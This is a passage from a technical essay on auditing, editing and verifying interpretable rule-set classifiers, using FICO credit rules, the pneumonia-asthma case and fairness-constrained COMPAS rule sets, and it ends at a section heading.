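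Sorting all the missed borrowers by nearest rule and failed condition shows where the model is too strict. The auditor then has to count the defaulters that a looser condition would also admit. If lowering the threshold from 76 to 73 would admit 30 missed borrowers and 45 defaulters, it is better to keep the threshold at 76, even if the result looks unfair to B.

### What an edit can change

*Bayes Point Rule Set Learning* (2022) calls one rule set a generalisation of another if it covers every case that the other covers. Adding a rule or dropping a condition always produces a generalisation. Deleting a rule or adding a condition does the opposite, so each of these edits can change decisions in only one direction.

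| Edit | Possible change | Errors it can correct | Errors it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a rule | yes to no | false positives | false negatives |
| Add a condition to a rule | yes to no | false positives | false negatives |
| Add a rule | no to yes | false negatives | false positives |
| Drop a condition from a rule | no to yes | false negatives | false positives |

Moving a threshold works the same way: a stricter one can only remove approvals, and a looser one can only add them.

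Deleting a rule changes the decision only for cases that no other rule covers, so the auditor also knows in advance which cases to check. In the invented example, deleting the quiet-file rule changes 60 decisions. This corrects 40 errors and creates 20, so the total number of errors falls from 275 to 255.

A better repair is to add the condition "oldest account at least five years old" to that rule. Suppose that 45 of the 60 applicants who depend on the rule have short files, and that 35 of those 45 defaulted and 10 repaid. The total then falls to 250. Because the lender used the held-back cases to choose between two repairs, it needs fresh cases to measure how well the repaired model works.

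Deleting a rule may not correct all of its wrong approvals, because rules overlap. The quiet-file rule fires on 65 defaulters, but 25 of them also meet another rule and would still be approved without it. The lender would have to delete or tighten all three rules to refuse an applicant who meets all three, but could approve a missed borrower with one change to one rule. The Hamming loss reflects this difference because, as Lawless and colleagues describe it, it counts the rules that someone would have to add or remove to correct each wrongly classified case. Deleting the quiet-file rule lowers the Hamming loss by 65 − 20 = 45, although it removes only 20 errors.

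Decision trees are less predictable to edit. The tree version of the FICO model first splits applicants by whether they have at least 23 satisfactory accounts. Lowering that threshold to 15 moves applicants with 15 to 22 accounts to the other branch. One with an estimate of 72 and a burden of 40% goes from refusal to approval, and one with an estimate of 80 and a burden of 70% goes from approval to refusal. In the rule set, the same change takes two edits. "Accounts ≥ 23" in rule 1 becomes "accounts ≥ 15", which can only add approvals, and "accounts ≤ 22" in rule 2 becomes "accounts ≤ 14", which can only remove them. The auditor can make one edit, count its effects, and then decide whether to make the other.

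Reordering a decision list can also change decisions both ways. Take this list:

1. If the applicant owns a home, approve;
2. else if the applicant has missed a payment, refuse;
3. else if the estimate is at least 76, approve;
4. else refuse.

If lines 1 and 3 are swapped, a homeowner with a missed payment and an estimate of 70 is refused rather than approved, and a tenant with a missed payment and an estimate of 80 is approved rather than refused. Editing a single line of a two-class list is safer, because deleting an "approve" line can only remove approvals. But the auditor has to read the lines above and below to know which applicants the change affects.

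In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people at a university to write and edit decision rules about incomes, house prices and heart disease while a display showed the rules' accuracy. Most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones supplied by the researchers, and many did not know where to set the thresholds. In a second experiment with 43 people, those who could edit a model understood it better than those who could only read it. Both experiments were small, used decision trees and involved mostly non-experts. Still, they suggest that an expert should choose which columns belong in a rule and whether high or low values should satisfy it, that the thresholds should be fitted to the data, and that somebody should measure how much accuracy is lost by following the expert's preferences.

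### One good account too many

As the first section showed, the FICO model approves an applicant with an estimate of 80, a burden of 70% and 22 satisfactory accounts, but refuses the same person with 23. With 23 accounts the applicant falls under rule 1, which has a stricter limit on burden.

The model has so few thresholds that a complete check fits in a table.

| Risk estimate | Revolving burden | Up to 22 accounts | 23 accounts or more |
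|---|---|---|---|
| ≤ 69 | any | refuse | refuse |
| 70 to 75 | ≤ 63% | refuse | approve |
| 70 to 75 | > 63% | refuse | refuse |
| ≥ 76 | ≤ 63% | approve | approve |
| ≥ 76 | > 63% and ≤ 78% | **approve** | **refuse** |
| ≥ 76 | > 78% | refuse | refuse |

The fifth row is the only one in which a better credit record counts against the applicant. Anyone with an estimate of at least 76 and a burden between those two limits loses the loan by completing a 23rd account in good standing.

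The column counts agreements on which the applicant paid on time, which may include loans repaid long ago, and the model has no condition on total debt. This weakens one defense a lender could try, which is that a tighter debt limit might make sense for people with many accounts because they may owe more in total. Someone with many accounts and cards that are 70% full, for example, may owe more than someone with few accounts and equally full cards.

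The reversal looks more like an artefact of how the model was built. Lawless and colleagues took their thresholds from the sample's deciles, the values that divide the applicants into ten roughly equal groups. The threshold between 22 and 23 accounts therefore reflects how applicants are distributed, and there is no reason to expect risk to jump there. Nothing in the training required the model to treat an extra good account as a sign of lower risk. Other learning methods produce similar flaws. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) compared boosted-tree models of credit default with and without directional constraints. On a Taiwanese dataset, the unconstrained model had spurious dips in risk as repayment delays got longer, and constraints removed them. Forcing the relationship in the opposite direction hurt the model's performance, which is some evidence that the expected directions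 were right.

Dervovic, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Log Odds*, list the expected directions for the FICO data column by column. Risk should fall as satisfactory accounts and the risk estimate rise, and should rise with revolving burden. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, call such constraints essential to the legal requirements for lending models. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) argues that every credit model should satisfy them, because otherwise the reasons given for a refusal won't be reasonable. With the FICO model, for example, an honest refusal letter to the applicant with 23 accounts would have to list a long record of good accounts among the reasons.

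Two repairs are possible, each with a single edit to rule 2.

- Drop "accounts ≤ 22". Rule 2 becomes "estimate ≥ 76 AND burden ≤ 78%", and both cells in the fifth row become "approve". This can only add approvals.
- Lower the burden limit from 78% to 63%. Both cells become "refuse". This can only remove approvals, and "accounts ≤ 22" then makes no difference and can go too.

Either way, the complexity falls from 8 to 7. To choose between them, the lender should look at how often people in that row repaid. If those with more accounts did repay less often, the reversal would reflect something true about these borrowers, and the lender would have to decide whether it could justify acting on it.

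A reader can often spot such trouble by checking the direction of each condition, without drawing up a table. If every condition in the approval rules points in the favourable direction ("at least" for good things, "at most" for bad ones), an improvement can't make any condition fail, so any rule that was met before is still met. The FICO model has one condition that points the wrong way, "accounts ≤ 22". Such a condition doesn't always cause a reversal. But if a model has no reversals, the auditor can delete every wrong-way condition from its rules without changing any decision, provided that each rule can be met by at least one possible case.

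This also gives a way to prevent reversals. A developer who wants approval rules can withhold conditions like "accounts ≤ 22" from the learning algorithm, which leaves it fewer rules to search. Rule sets can therefore respect directional constraints as easily as models that add up points. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* favors those models partly because they can easily respect such constraints, and describes rules as unnatural for data with many numerical columns.

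### Letting a solver search

With more columns and rules, a hand-drawn table soon becomes impractical, and a SAT solver can do the search. To look for reversals on satisfactory accounts, the auditor asks it for two applicants, x and x′, such that

- x′ has more satisfactory accounts than x and the same values in every other column;
- at least one rule fires on x;
- no rule fires on x′.

For the FICO model, the solver could return the pair with 22 and 23 accounts. If it proves that no such pair exists, the proof covers all possible applicants, including those with combinations of feature values that never appear in the test data.

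*A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (2024) describes a similar check for Bayesian networks, which link variables by probabilities. The check compares three copies of the model, with increasing values of one feature, and looks for a decision that flips and then flips back. In one example, a loan approval should change at most once as the credit score rises. This check would find nothing for satisfactory accounts in the FICO model, because the model has only one cutoff in that column. The decision flips only once, but in the wrong direction, so the auditor also has to specify the direction in the query.

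Solvers can also find dead rules, which never affect a decision. To test a rule, the solver searches for a case where only that rule fires. If none exists, the rule is dead and can be removed. A rule "estimate ≥ 82 AND burden ≤ 30%" would be dead in either repaired version of the FICO model, since anyone who meets it already meets the repaired rule 2. An idle rule, by contrast, could change the decision for some possible applicant but hasn't for any in the data.

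A policy that forbids certain approvals is much easier to check than one that requires them. Suppose the bank's policy is never to lend to anyone with a burden above 80%. The auditor can check separately whether each approval rule could accept such a person. The FICO rules cap the burden at 63% and 78%, so they comply. Now suppose the policy is always to lend to anyone with an estimate of at least 85 and a burden of at most 30%. An applicant who meets those terms but satisfies none of the rules would breach the policy, so the auditor has to consider all the rules together. The FICO model complies with this policy too, because rule 1 accepts such people if they have at least 23 accounts and rule 2 accepts them if they have fewer.

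The auditor has to give the solver some facts that people take for granted. After binarisation, "estimate > 69" and "estimate > 75" are separate yes/no conditions, and unless the auditor specifies that the second implies the first, the solver may report a reversal for an applicant who cannot exist. The search can also be slow for long rule sets, but readable models are usually small enough to avoid this.

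Even a solver checks only the rules the auditor gives it, and the program that runs them may contain others. When Lawless and colleagues processed the FICO data, they treated every comparison with a missing value as false, a convention that doesn't appear in the two printed rules. An applicant with no figure for revolving burden therefore fails both "burden ≤ 63%" and "burden ≤ 78%", and the model refuses that person whatever else is in the file.

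Missing values can also make the approval and refusal versions disagree, even though they agree on every complete record. Suppose an applicant has 30 accounts, an estimate of 80 and no burden figure. No approval rule fires, so the approval version refuses the loan. In the refusal version from the first section, "burden > 63%" and "burden > 78%" are also false, so no refusal rule fires and the same applicant gets the loan. An auditor should test the running program with blank fields, and the developer should write the intended treatment of missing values into the rules.

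### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known case for reading a model before using it is a mid-1990s comparison of learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, recalls that neural networks were the most accurate, but the team decided they were not safe to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. They did so because a rule learner had produced, from the same data, the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying.

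Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often, because doctors considered them to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. They also tended to seek help sooner. The model reflected their lower death rate but not the reason for it. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) points out that a hospital using such a model without reading it would have given these patients lower priority for admission, and so denied them the care that had helped them survive.

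Test accuracy could not have exposed the problem. As Lage and colleagues note in retelling the case, the extra treatment lowered the death rate in the test data too, so the dangerous rule looked correct there. Reading the rule revealed the error, but only to someone who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

The rules also revealed only some of the problems in the data. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the data contained similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed them at first because the rule learner had produced no rules about either condition. The researchers found them years later, when they fitted an additive model that shows a separate effect for each column. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou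 and colleagues, is the most cited account of that later work. A short rule set mentions few columns, and an auditor can learn from it only about those. This is enough to judge the rule set itself, since a column it doesn't use can't directly affect its decisions, but it can't show that the data, or a neural network trained on the same data, is free of such patterns.

How to fix the asthma effect is partly a medical judgement. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit to an additive model that gives asthmatic patients average risk instead of reduced risk. The paper calls the edit conservative, since one could argue that their risk should be above average.

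In a rule set for sending patients home, deleting the asthma rule can only move patients from "send home" to "admit", which is the safer direction. But rules overlap, so an asthmatic patient may still meet another rule, perhaps one for people under 50 with normal blood pressure. That rule's precision may be partly due to the intensive care that asthmatic patients received. Adding the condition "no asthma" to every remaining rule prevents the model from sending home anyone whose record shows asthma.

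### Putting the rules in front of experts

The pneumonia researchers noticed the asthma rule without a formal procedure. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, tested a systematic way to find such rules. They used the records of 24,508 cases to learn 126 rules for predicting deaths in intensive care. Their model adds up weighted rules instead of joining them with OR, but each rule still describes a group of patients by an AND of conditions. Fifteen clinicians rated each group's risk without seeing the actual death rates, taking 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per rule. The researchers then ranked the rules by how far the ratings differed from the data.

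The biggest disagreements exposed two problems. One was with a coma score, where a low value means the patient is unresponsive. Staff can't assess responsiveness in patients on a breathing tube, and the database had given those patients the lowest possible score. Among patients with low scores, 28% of those without a tube died, compared with 19% of the much larger group with one. The clinicians had rated low scores as more dangerous than the data suggested because they assumed that all these patients were unresponsive.

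The other problem involved a measure of blood oxygen, which was missing for 54% of patients. Someone had filled the gaps with the average. Most of the patients with missing values had no breathing tube, so the model was using the oxygen figure largely as a sign of whether a patient had one. Clinicians considered high oxygen readings reassuring, and they were right about patients without a tube. Among patients with readings above a certain level, 4.6% of those without a tube died, compared with 13% of those with one.

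The clinicians were sometimes wrong, underestimating the danger of high blood urea and bilirubin and overestimating the effect of old age in otherwise stable patients. A disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate a rule before deleting it. Removing the most disputed rules made predictions worse on test data from the same source, but better on recoded records and on patients from later years. Removing every rule with any real disagreement, which left 53 rules, made predictions worse again.

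Asking experts to rate the rules before showing them the figures seems worth copying, because an expert who already knows that a rule has 80% precision can easily think of a reason why it should.

When there are too many rules for this, the auditor has to choose where to start. For *RuleExplorer*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) consulted eight specialists from banks and trading companies about tools for reading models with tens of thousands of rules. The specialists wanted to see the common rules to decide whether to trust the model, the rare, odd rules to find its flaws, and the training cases behind each rule. The tool gives each rule an oddness score by predicting its class from its conditions and measuring how surprising the actual class is. This score can't work directly on a rule set where every rule has the same class, but an auditor can start with the rules that cover the fewest cases.

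### What an audit can miss

A rule can be accurate because one of its conditions is correlated with a factor that isn't in the rule. Li and colleagues give the example of a credit card model that approves people partly because they have a driving licence. Having a licence doesn't make anyone repay, but other applicants who met the same conditions usually had a good credit history and a certain income. An auditor can see the licence condition, but needs outside knowledge, or data on the missing factor, to work out what it is a proxy for. A postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity in the same way.

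Bad labels are harder to detect, because every figure in the audit depends on them. The FICO label records how borrowers repaid, so it exists only for people who got an account. Chen and colleagues, who worked with these data, add that the applicants had already been screened for default risk by a method FICO didn't publish. A precision of 80% among these people may not hold for everyone who applies for credit. The label in the pneumonia data correctly recorded who died after treatment, but the hospital needed to know who would die without it.

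Each threshold also makes the prediction jump between similar people. An auditor can compare the outcomes of people just above and just below a cutoff, but this takes many cases, and when cutoffs are set at deciles, the data may show no matching jump in outcomes. Some jumps in the prediction come from a lack of data. In the additive pneumonia model, the predicted chance of death rises by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, and *Interpretability, Then What?* smooths out that jump by hand.

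Reversals are also harder to find in a longer rule set. On the census income data, the most accurate rule sets of Lawless and colleagues had an average complexity of 88, which is 22 rules if each has three conditions. At the clinicians' pace of 20 seconds per rule, someone could read them in under ten minutes. But the FICO reversal appears only when a reader compares the two rules, and 22 rules form 231 pairs, before counting problems that involve three or more rules. For a model of that size, the auditor can still trace errors and count coverage rule by rule, but should use a solver to search for reversals.

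### After an update

Retraining can replace every rule, even if the new model performs about as well as the old one, and the audit then starts again from nothing. Simmons, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees*, warn that organisations may keep outdated models in use because they lack the resources to audit a new one. Their algorithm updates a tree by minimising

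errors + α · (size of the tree) + β · (number of changed nodes),

where a higher β preserves more of the old tree. On six large datasets, updating with β = 1 cost only a fraction of a percent in accuracy compared with training a new tree. With β = 0, the algorithm keeps an old branch if replacing it would bring no gain on the training data, and even this usually preserved more of the tree than full retraining, with no loss of accuracy.

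In a tree, changing one test alters which cases reach the nodes below it, so Simmons and colleagues count all of those nodes as changed. A new test at the root means auditing the whole tree again. In a rule set, changing one rule doesn't change what the others mean, so the auditor needs to read only the new and altered ones. The integer program for learning rule sets could favour old rules by adding a small penalty β to the loss for every selected rule that wasn't in the previous model. This needs no extra constraints, and in column generation it raises the reduced cost of each new rule by β.

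The auditor should then run both versions on the same recent cases and list the people whose decisions change, separating new approvals from new refusals. The auditor can trace each new approval to a rule that was added or loosened, and each new refusal to one that was deleted or tightened.

Rules that haven't changed still need new figures. A rule's unique coverage depends on the other rules, so one that mattered little last year may now be the only one that covers hundreds of applicants. The data can change as well. The maintainers of the hospital database that Gennatas and colleagues used recoded its underlying tables between two versions, and the recorded heart rates of the same patients shifted. A rule with the condition "heart rate ≤ 94" could then cover different people.

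## Limiting unequal error rates between groups

If an audit shows that a finished model has a higher error rate for one group than for another, repairing it rule by rule may take many attempts. Lawless and colleagues instead added limits on the difference in error rates to the integer program that selects the rules, so the solver can choose only rule sets that meet those limits.

### Two definitions

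Suppose that 400 women and 600 men in a bank's records repaid their loans, and that a model would have refused 80 of those women and 90 of those men. The false negative rate, the share of positive cases that the model misses, is 20% for the women and 15% for the men. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the model wrongly accepts. For group g,

FNR_g = P(ŷ = 0 | y = 1, group g) and FPR_g = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, group g).

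Equality of opportunity requires the two groups to have equal false negative rates (FNR_1 = FNR_2). Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates (FPR_1 = FPR_2). *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* (Günlük and Lawless, 2021), an early version of the same work, explains that equality of opportunity suits loans and hiring, where rejecting a good applicant harms society more than accepting a bad one.

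That advice assumes the positive class is the outcome people want. In the COMPAS data, the positive class is reoffending, so a false negative is a reoffender the model fails to flag. A false positive harms a defendant who would not have reoffended, and equality of opportunity does not limit false positives. For bail, a developer should therefore use equalized odds or make "will not reoffend" the positive class.

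Exact equality can rarely be achieved, so the developer sets a tolerance ε. With ε = 0.05, the bank's model barely passes the test for equality of opportunity.

### From definitions to constraints

In the integer program, e_i is 1 if the model misses positive case i. Let P_1 and P_2 be the positive cases in the two groups. Equality of opportunity then becomes

(1/|P_1|) · (sum of e_i over P_1) − (1/|P_2|) · (sum of e_i over P_2) ≤ ε,

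together with the same constraint with the groups swapped. The group sizes are fixed numbers, so both constraints are linear.

They also give the solver a way to cheat. It could set e_i to 1 for men whom the rules do cover, which raises the men's error rate on paper and closes the gap without changing a single decision. Lawless and colleagues block this with another constraint for each positive case:

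C · e_i + 2 · (number of selected rules that fire on i) ≤ C.

If e_i is 1, the constraint prevents any selected rule from matching the case. If e_i is 0, the constraint has no effect, because every rule has a complexity of at least 2 and the total complexity of the selected rules can't exceed C.

For false positives, they use the same shortcut as in the Hamming loss and count rules instead of people. With N_1 and N_2 for the negative cases in each group, the constraint is

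(1/|N_1|) · (number of rule firings on N_1) − (1/|N_2|) · (number of rule firings on N_2) ≤ ε,

again in both directions.

This stand-in can miss a large gap in error rates. For example, a model may have four rules, and each group may have four negative cases. Each rule fires on a different member of group 1, while all four fire on the same member of group 2. Both groups have four firings among four people, so the constraint measures no gap. But the model wrongly accepts all four people in group 1 and only one of the four in group 2, a true gap of 75 percentage points. Lawless, Dash and colleagues use a larger construction of this kind to prove that no multiple of ε limits the true gap.

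This failure can occur only when more than one rule fires on the same negative case. Otherwise, the number of firings on negative cases equals the number of false positives, and the constraint is exact. In tests by Günlük and Lawless on three datasets, the true gap never exceeded ε on the training data. It sometimes did on new data, as expected of any limit enforced on a sample.

### Tests against other fair classifiers

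Lawless and colleagues compared their rule sets with three other methods on three datasets: adult (income prediction for 48,842 people), COMPAS (5,278 Black and white defendants) and default (30,000 credit card customers). The protected attribute was race in COMPAS and gender in the other two. Zafar and colleagues' method fits a logistic regression under an approximate fairness limit. Hardt and colleagues' method adjusts a finished model, here a logistic regression, by giving each group its own cut-off. The third method, from the open-source package Fairlearn, produces a randomised classifier, here built from decision trees.

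The first test imposed no fairness limit. "Gap" is the larger of the differences in false negative and false positive rates, in percentage points.

| | Rule sets | Zafar | Hardt | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: accuracy | 82.5% | 85.2% | 83.0% | 82.4% |
| Adult: gap | 7.6 | 11.9 | 18.2 | 11.5 |
| COMPAS: accuracy | 67.6% | 64.6% | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| COMPAS: gap | 24.1 | 47.6 | 27.0 | 24.9 |
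| Default: accuracy | 82.0% | 81.2% | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| Default: gap | 1.9 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |

On the adult dataset, the rule sets did worse than both logistic regressions, trailing the better one by 2.7 points. The two gaps of zero on the default dataset came from models that predicted the same class for everyone. Such a model misses either all the positive cases in both groups or none, so it satisfies both fairness definitions exactly but is useless. A small gap is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

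When Lawless and colleagues then tightened the limits, the rule sets gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on COMPAS and default, and did best on all three datasets when the gap had to stay below 2.5 points. The COMPAS result is more impressive because, on default, the unconstrained rule sets already had nearly equal error rates for men and women, and two of the three competing methods had learned nothing. The researchers also tried Fair CORELS, which learns fair decision lists, but could not reproduce its published performance with the public code, so it is still unclear how the rule sets compare with the method most similar to them.

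Stricter fairness limits made the rule sets only a little harder to read. Under equality of opportunity, tightening ε from 0.5 to 0.01 raised the average complexity from 9.2 to 11.2 on COMPAS and from 9.3 to 11.4 on default. On adult it rose from 50.5 to 59.9, but those rule sets were already too long to take in at a glance at ε = 0.5.

A lender also can't tell from a smaller gap who gained. *Fair and Actionable Causal Prescription Ruleset* (2025) learned rules that recommend actions to people and estimated how much each group would benefit. On data from the programmers' website Stack Overflow, a fairness limit cut the gap in expected benefit from about 14,200 to 10,000. The protected group's benefit fell from about 18,400 to 18,000, and the gap narrowed only because everyone else's fell further, from 32,600 to 28,000. On German credit data, limits on fairness and coverage together raised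 the protected group's benefit from 0.27 to 0.31 and lowered everyone else's from 0.39 to 0.29. An auditor should look at each group's rates before and after a limit is applied, as well as the difference between groups.

### Two rule sets for reoffending

Lawless and colleagues print a pair of COMPAS rule sets from one split of the data. "Score factor" is true when COMPAS, the commercial risk tool after which the dataset is named, rated the defendant a high risk. Without a fairness constraint, the model predicts reoffending if

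1. score factor is true AND the charge is not a misdemeanour; OR
2. not Black AND score factor is true AND the charge is a misdemeanour AND age < 45 AND male; OR
3. Black AND score factor is true AND priors ≥ 10 AND age < 45 AND male.

It was right about 67.2% of the test cases, with a gap between Black and white defendants of 20 points in the false negative rate and 22 points in the false positive rate. With equalized odds and ε = 0.05, the model predicts reoffending if

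1. not Black AND score factor is true AND age < 45; OR
2. Black AND score factor is true AND the charge is a misdemeanour AND age < 45 AND male.

Accuracy fell to 65.1%, and the gaps shrank to 1 and 3.4 points. If the split held back a tenth of the data, as in the other tests, about 11 more people were misclassified, too few to measure precisely how much the fairness constraint reduces accuracy. The gaps shrank by much more. The stand-in for false positives was exact here because one rule applies only to Black defendants and the other only to white ones.

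The table shows whom each model flags among defendants under 45 with a high COMPAS score.

| Defendant | Charge | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | felony | yes | yes |
| White man | misdemeanour | yes | yes |
| White woman | felony | yes | yes |
| White woman | misdemeanour | no | yes |
| Black man | felony | yes | **no** |
| Black man | misdemeanour | only with 10 or more priors | **yes** |
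| Black woman | felony | yes | no |
| Black woman | misdemeanour | no | no |

Every rule in both models requires a high COMPAS score, so the models can differ from COMPAS only by predicting that someone it rated high risk will not reoffend. They can never identify a reoffender whom COMPAS rated low risk. Günlük and Lawless interpret the fair model as evidence that COMPAS is biased, because its score seems to predict reoffending well for white defendants but needs extra conditions for Black defendants.

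Those extra conditions are hard to defend. The fair model would flag a 30-year-old Black man for a misdemeanour but not for a felony. The constraint roughly fixes how many people in each group the model may get wrong, but it doesn't require a sensible choice of whom to flag.

### The group that no rule reaches

The fair model never predicts reoffending for a Black woman, because rule 1 excludes Black people and rule 2 excludes women. Her race and gender together are a sufficient reason (as defined in the section on explanations) for "no", whatever her age, charge or record.

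Lawless and colleagues report this omission for both rule sets, but in the printed rules it holds only for the fair one. The unconstrained model's first rule doesn't use race or gender, so it flags a Black woman who has a high score and a felony charge. The 2021 version of the paper attributes the omission only to the fair model.

Overall error rates do not show the problem. The error rate for Black women was 30%, below the paper's average of 37% for the test data. Because the model clears all of them, that 30% is the share who reoffended, their false negative rate is 100%, and their false positive rate is zero.

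The constraint did not prevent this because it compares only Black defendants with white ones. Suppose the model misses 45% of white reoffenders, and the data contain 1,000 Black reoffenders, 100 of them women. If the model misses all 100 women and 350 of the 900 men (39%), it misses 450 of the 1,000 Black reoffenders, which is also 45%. The constraint is satisfied because the lower miss rate for men offsets the 100% rate for women.

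This harms Black women if a flag leads to a place in a support programme, because none of them ever gets one. If a flag leads to detention instead, Black women benefit and others are worse off.

A table of error rates split by race and gender together would also have revealed the omission, even for an opaque model. But when people can read the rules, nobody has to think of that split in advance, and the finding doesn't depend on the sample. Black women who reoffended make up 3% of the data, or about 160 people. If a tenth of the data were held back for testing, it would include about 16 of them. Missing all 16 would be strong evidence of a problem, while the rules prove that the model will miss every future case too. However, a reader would need data as well as the rules to find that a model misses, say, 70% of one group and 45% of another.

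### What constraints on combined groups would cost

Lawless and colleagues suggest treating Black men, Black women, white men and white women as four groups and limiting the gap in error rates between each pair. With six pairs and two directions per pair, this takes 12 constraints for false negatives and 12 for false positives, which a solver can handle easily. If the rates for all four groups are within ε of each other, so are the overall rates for men and women, and those for Black and white defendants, because each overall rate is an average of its subgroups' rates. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) makes the same point about equal selection rates. Small gaps by sex and by race separately don't guarantee small gaps among the four groups, as *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) notes and the COMPAS model illustrates.

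The model would need at least one change that lets it flag Black women, such as a third rule. Accuracy could fall only slightly, but some individuals would be harmed. Suppose the other groups have a false negative rate of 45% and a false positive rate of 25%, and the new rule produces the same rates among 200 Black women, of whom 60 reoffend. It catches 33 of the 60 and wrongly flags 35 of the other 140. Total errors rise only from 60 to 62, but the old model had correctly cleared those 35 women.

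Small groups also make the limits hard to verify. If a group has only 16 reoffenders in the test set, misclassifying one more of them raises its false negative rate by about six percentage points, more than a tolerance of five allows. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes this as a general problem in which, as groups are divided more finely, the uncertainty of each estimate eventually exceeds the disparity being measured. The paper's remedy penalises only the part of a gap that chance can't explain, so it may leave a real gap in a small group uncorrected.

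The number of groups grows rapidly with more attributes. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) traces the study of such hidden gaps to Michael Kearns and colleagues, who in 2018 named the problem fairness gerrymandering and showed that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) objects that a thousand or more constraints could leave no good solution, or none at all, and that nobody can say where to stop dividing people. For rule sets, some solution always exists under these two definitions, because a model with no rules satisfies both. The main risk is that the solver will return a model with few or no rules.

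Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, cite the fair rule sets and argue that treating every combination of groups as its own group won't work, because too few people fall into each. Their solver finds a candidate model, searches for the subgroup with the largest gap, adds a constraint for that subgroup if the gap is too large, and repeats. One census dataset had 56 million possible subgroups, yet no run on any of the five datasets needed more than 47 constraints. Accuracy fell modestly, and on new data the largest gap was mostly less than 1.5 times the limit. The framework allows rule sets, but they tested it only on linear models.

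Němeček and colleagues' measure multiplies each gap by the group's share of the data, which keeps tiny groups from dominating but can also allow severe treatment of a small group. Suppose a model misses 45% of all reoffenders but 100% of those in one group. If that group's reoffenders make up 3% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.03 × 0.55 = 0.0165, which exceeds the limit of 0.01 that the researchers mostly used. If they make up 1%, the weighted gap is 0.0055 and the model passes.

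A lender can also choose a fair model from the Rashomon set without adding new constraints, provided the set contains one. Ciaperoni and colleagues did this by considering only the fairest quarter of the set.

### Race as a condition

The fair COMPAS model applies one rule to white defendants and another to Black defendants. It gives a 30-year-old white man with a high score and a felony charge a "yes", but a Black man with the same record a "no". Many laws forbid such disparate treatment whatever its purpose. US lenders, for example, may not base credit decisions on race or sex. Günlük and Lawless argue that including the protected attribute can lead to fairer results, but they defend doing so only where no rule against disparate treatment applies.

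The method doesn't require the rules to use the protected attribute. A developer can remove every condition on race from the candidate rules and still use race in the constraints, which apply only during training. All defendants then face the same rules. The published experiments all gave the models the protected attribute, so they don't show how much accuracy would fall if the rules couldn't use it. Hardt and colleagues' method is harder to adapt because it uses each person's group to choose the cut-off.

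Removing both the conditions on race and the error-rate constraints would be a mistake, because other columns can act as proxies for race. Even with the constraints, the solver may meet its target by using such a proxy, but the rules will show which columns it used.

### Equal errors and the meaning of a "yes"

A model is calibrated between groups if its prediction implies the same chance of reoffending in each group. For a yes/no model, this requires equal precision, the share of people flagged as likely to reoffend who do. If half of one group and 30% of another reoffend, a model with a 45% false negative rate and a 25% false positive rate in both groups can't have equal precision. With 200 people in each group, 55 of the 80 people flagged in the first would reoffend (69%), compared with 33 of the 68 flagged in the second (49%).

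| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 100 | 60 |
| Correctly flagged | 55 | 33 |
| Wrongly flagged | 25 | 35 |
| Precision | 69% | 49% |

A judge should be much less confident in a "yes" for someone from the second group. To equalise precision, the model would need stricter criteria for flagging people in that group, and the error rates would then diverge. No model can exactly equalise both precision and error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

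Several fairness criteria can hold approximately at the same time. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) adjusted existing classifiers so that selection rates, error rates and precision were all roughly equal between groups on COMPAS and on census income data, with a loss of accuracy close to the smallest possible. Their method chooses at random between cut-offs that differ by group, so two people who match in every column, including race and gender, may get different answers, whereas a rule set always gives them the same answer.

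### Arrests instead of offences

The COMPAS label records whether police arrested someone again, so it misses people who reoffend without being caught. If police watch one group more closely, a classifier with equal error rates on the labels can still treat the groups unequally.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, and a model flags 60% of the reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in both groups. Its error rates are therefore equal across the groups. But police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in the first group and only 40% in the second, and reoffenders who are not arrested are recorded as not having reoffended. The measured false positive rate is then 168 out of 680 in the first group, or 25%, and 264 out of 840 in the second, or 31%.

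This model would violate the constraint at ε = 0.05. The solver could meet the constraint by flagging more innocent people in the group that police already watch more closely. Neither the rules nor the error rates would reveal this mistake, and correcting it would require an outside estimate of how many offences in each group go unrecorded.

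## Do high-stakes decisions call for rule sets?

The best-known argument for readable models comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, an expanded version of the workshop paper from which the first section took its account of high-stakes decisions. Applied to rule sets, the argument runs like this:

1. Institutions owe true and checkable reasons to the people their decisions can seriously harm.
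2. A post hoc explanation of an opaque model may be false.
3. On tabular data, a readable model costs little or no accuracy.
4. Rule sets are readable.
5. So institutions should use rule sets to decide on credit, bail and medical care.

Rudin recommends interpretable models of any kind and discusses logical models as only one of them, so the case for rule sets in particular needs a separate argument.

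### Reasons that people can check

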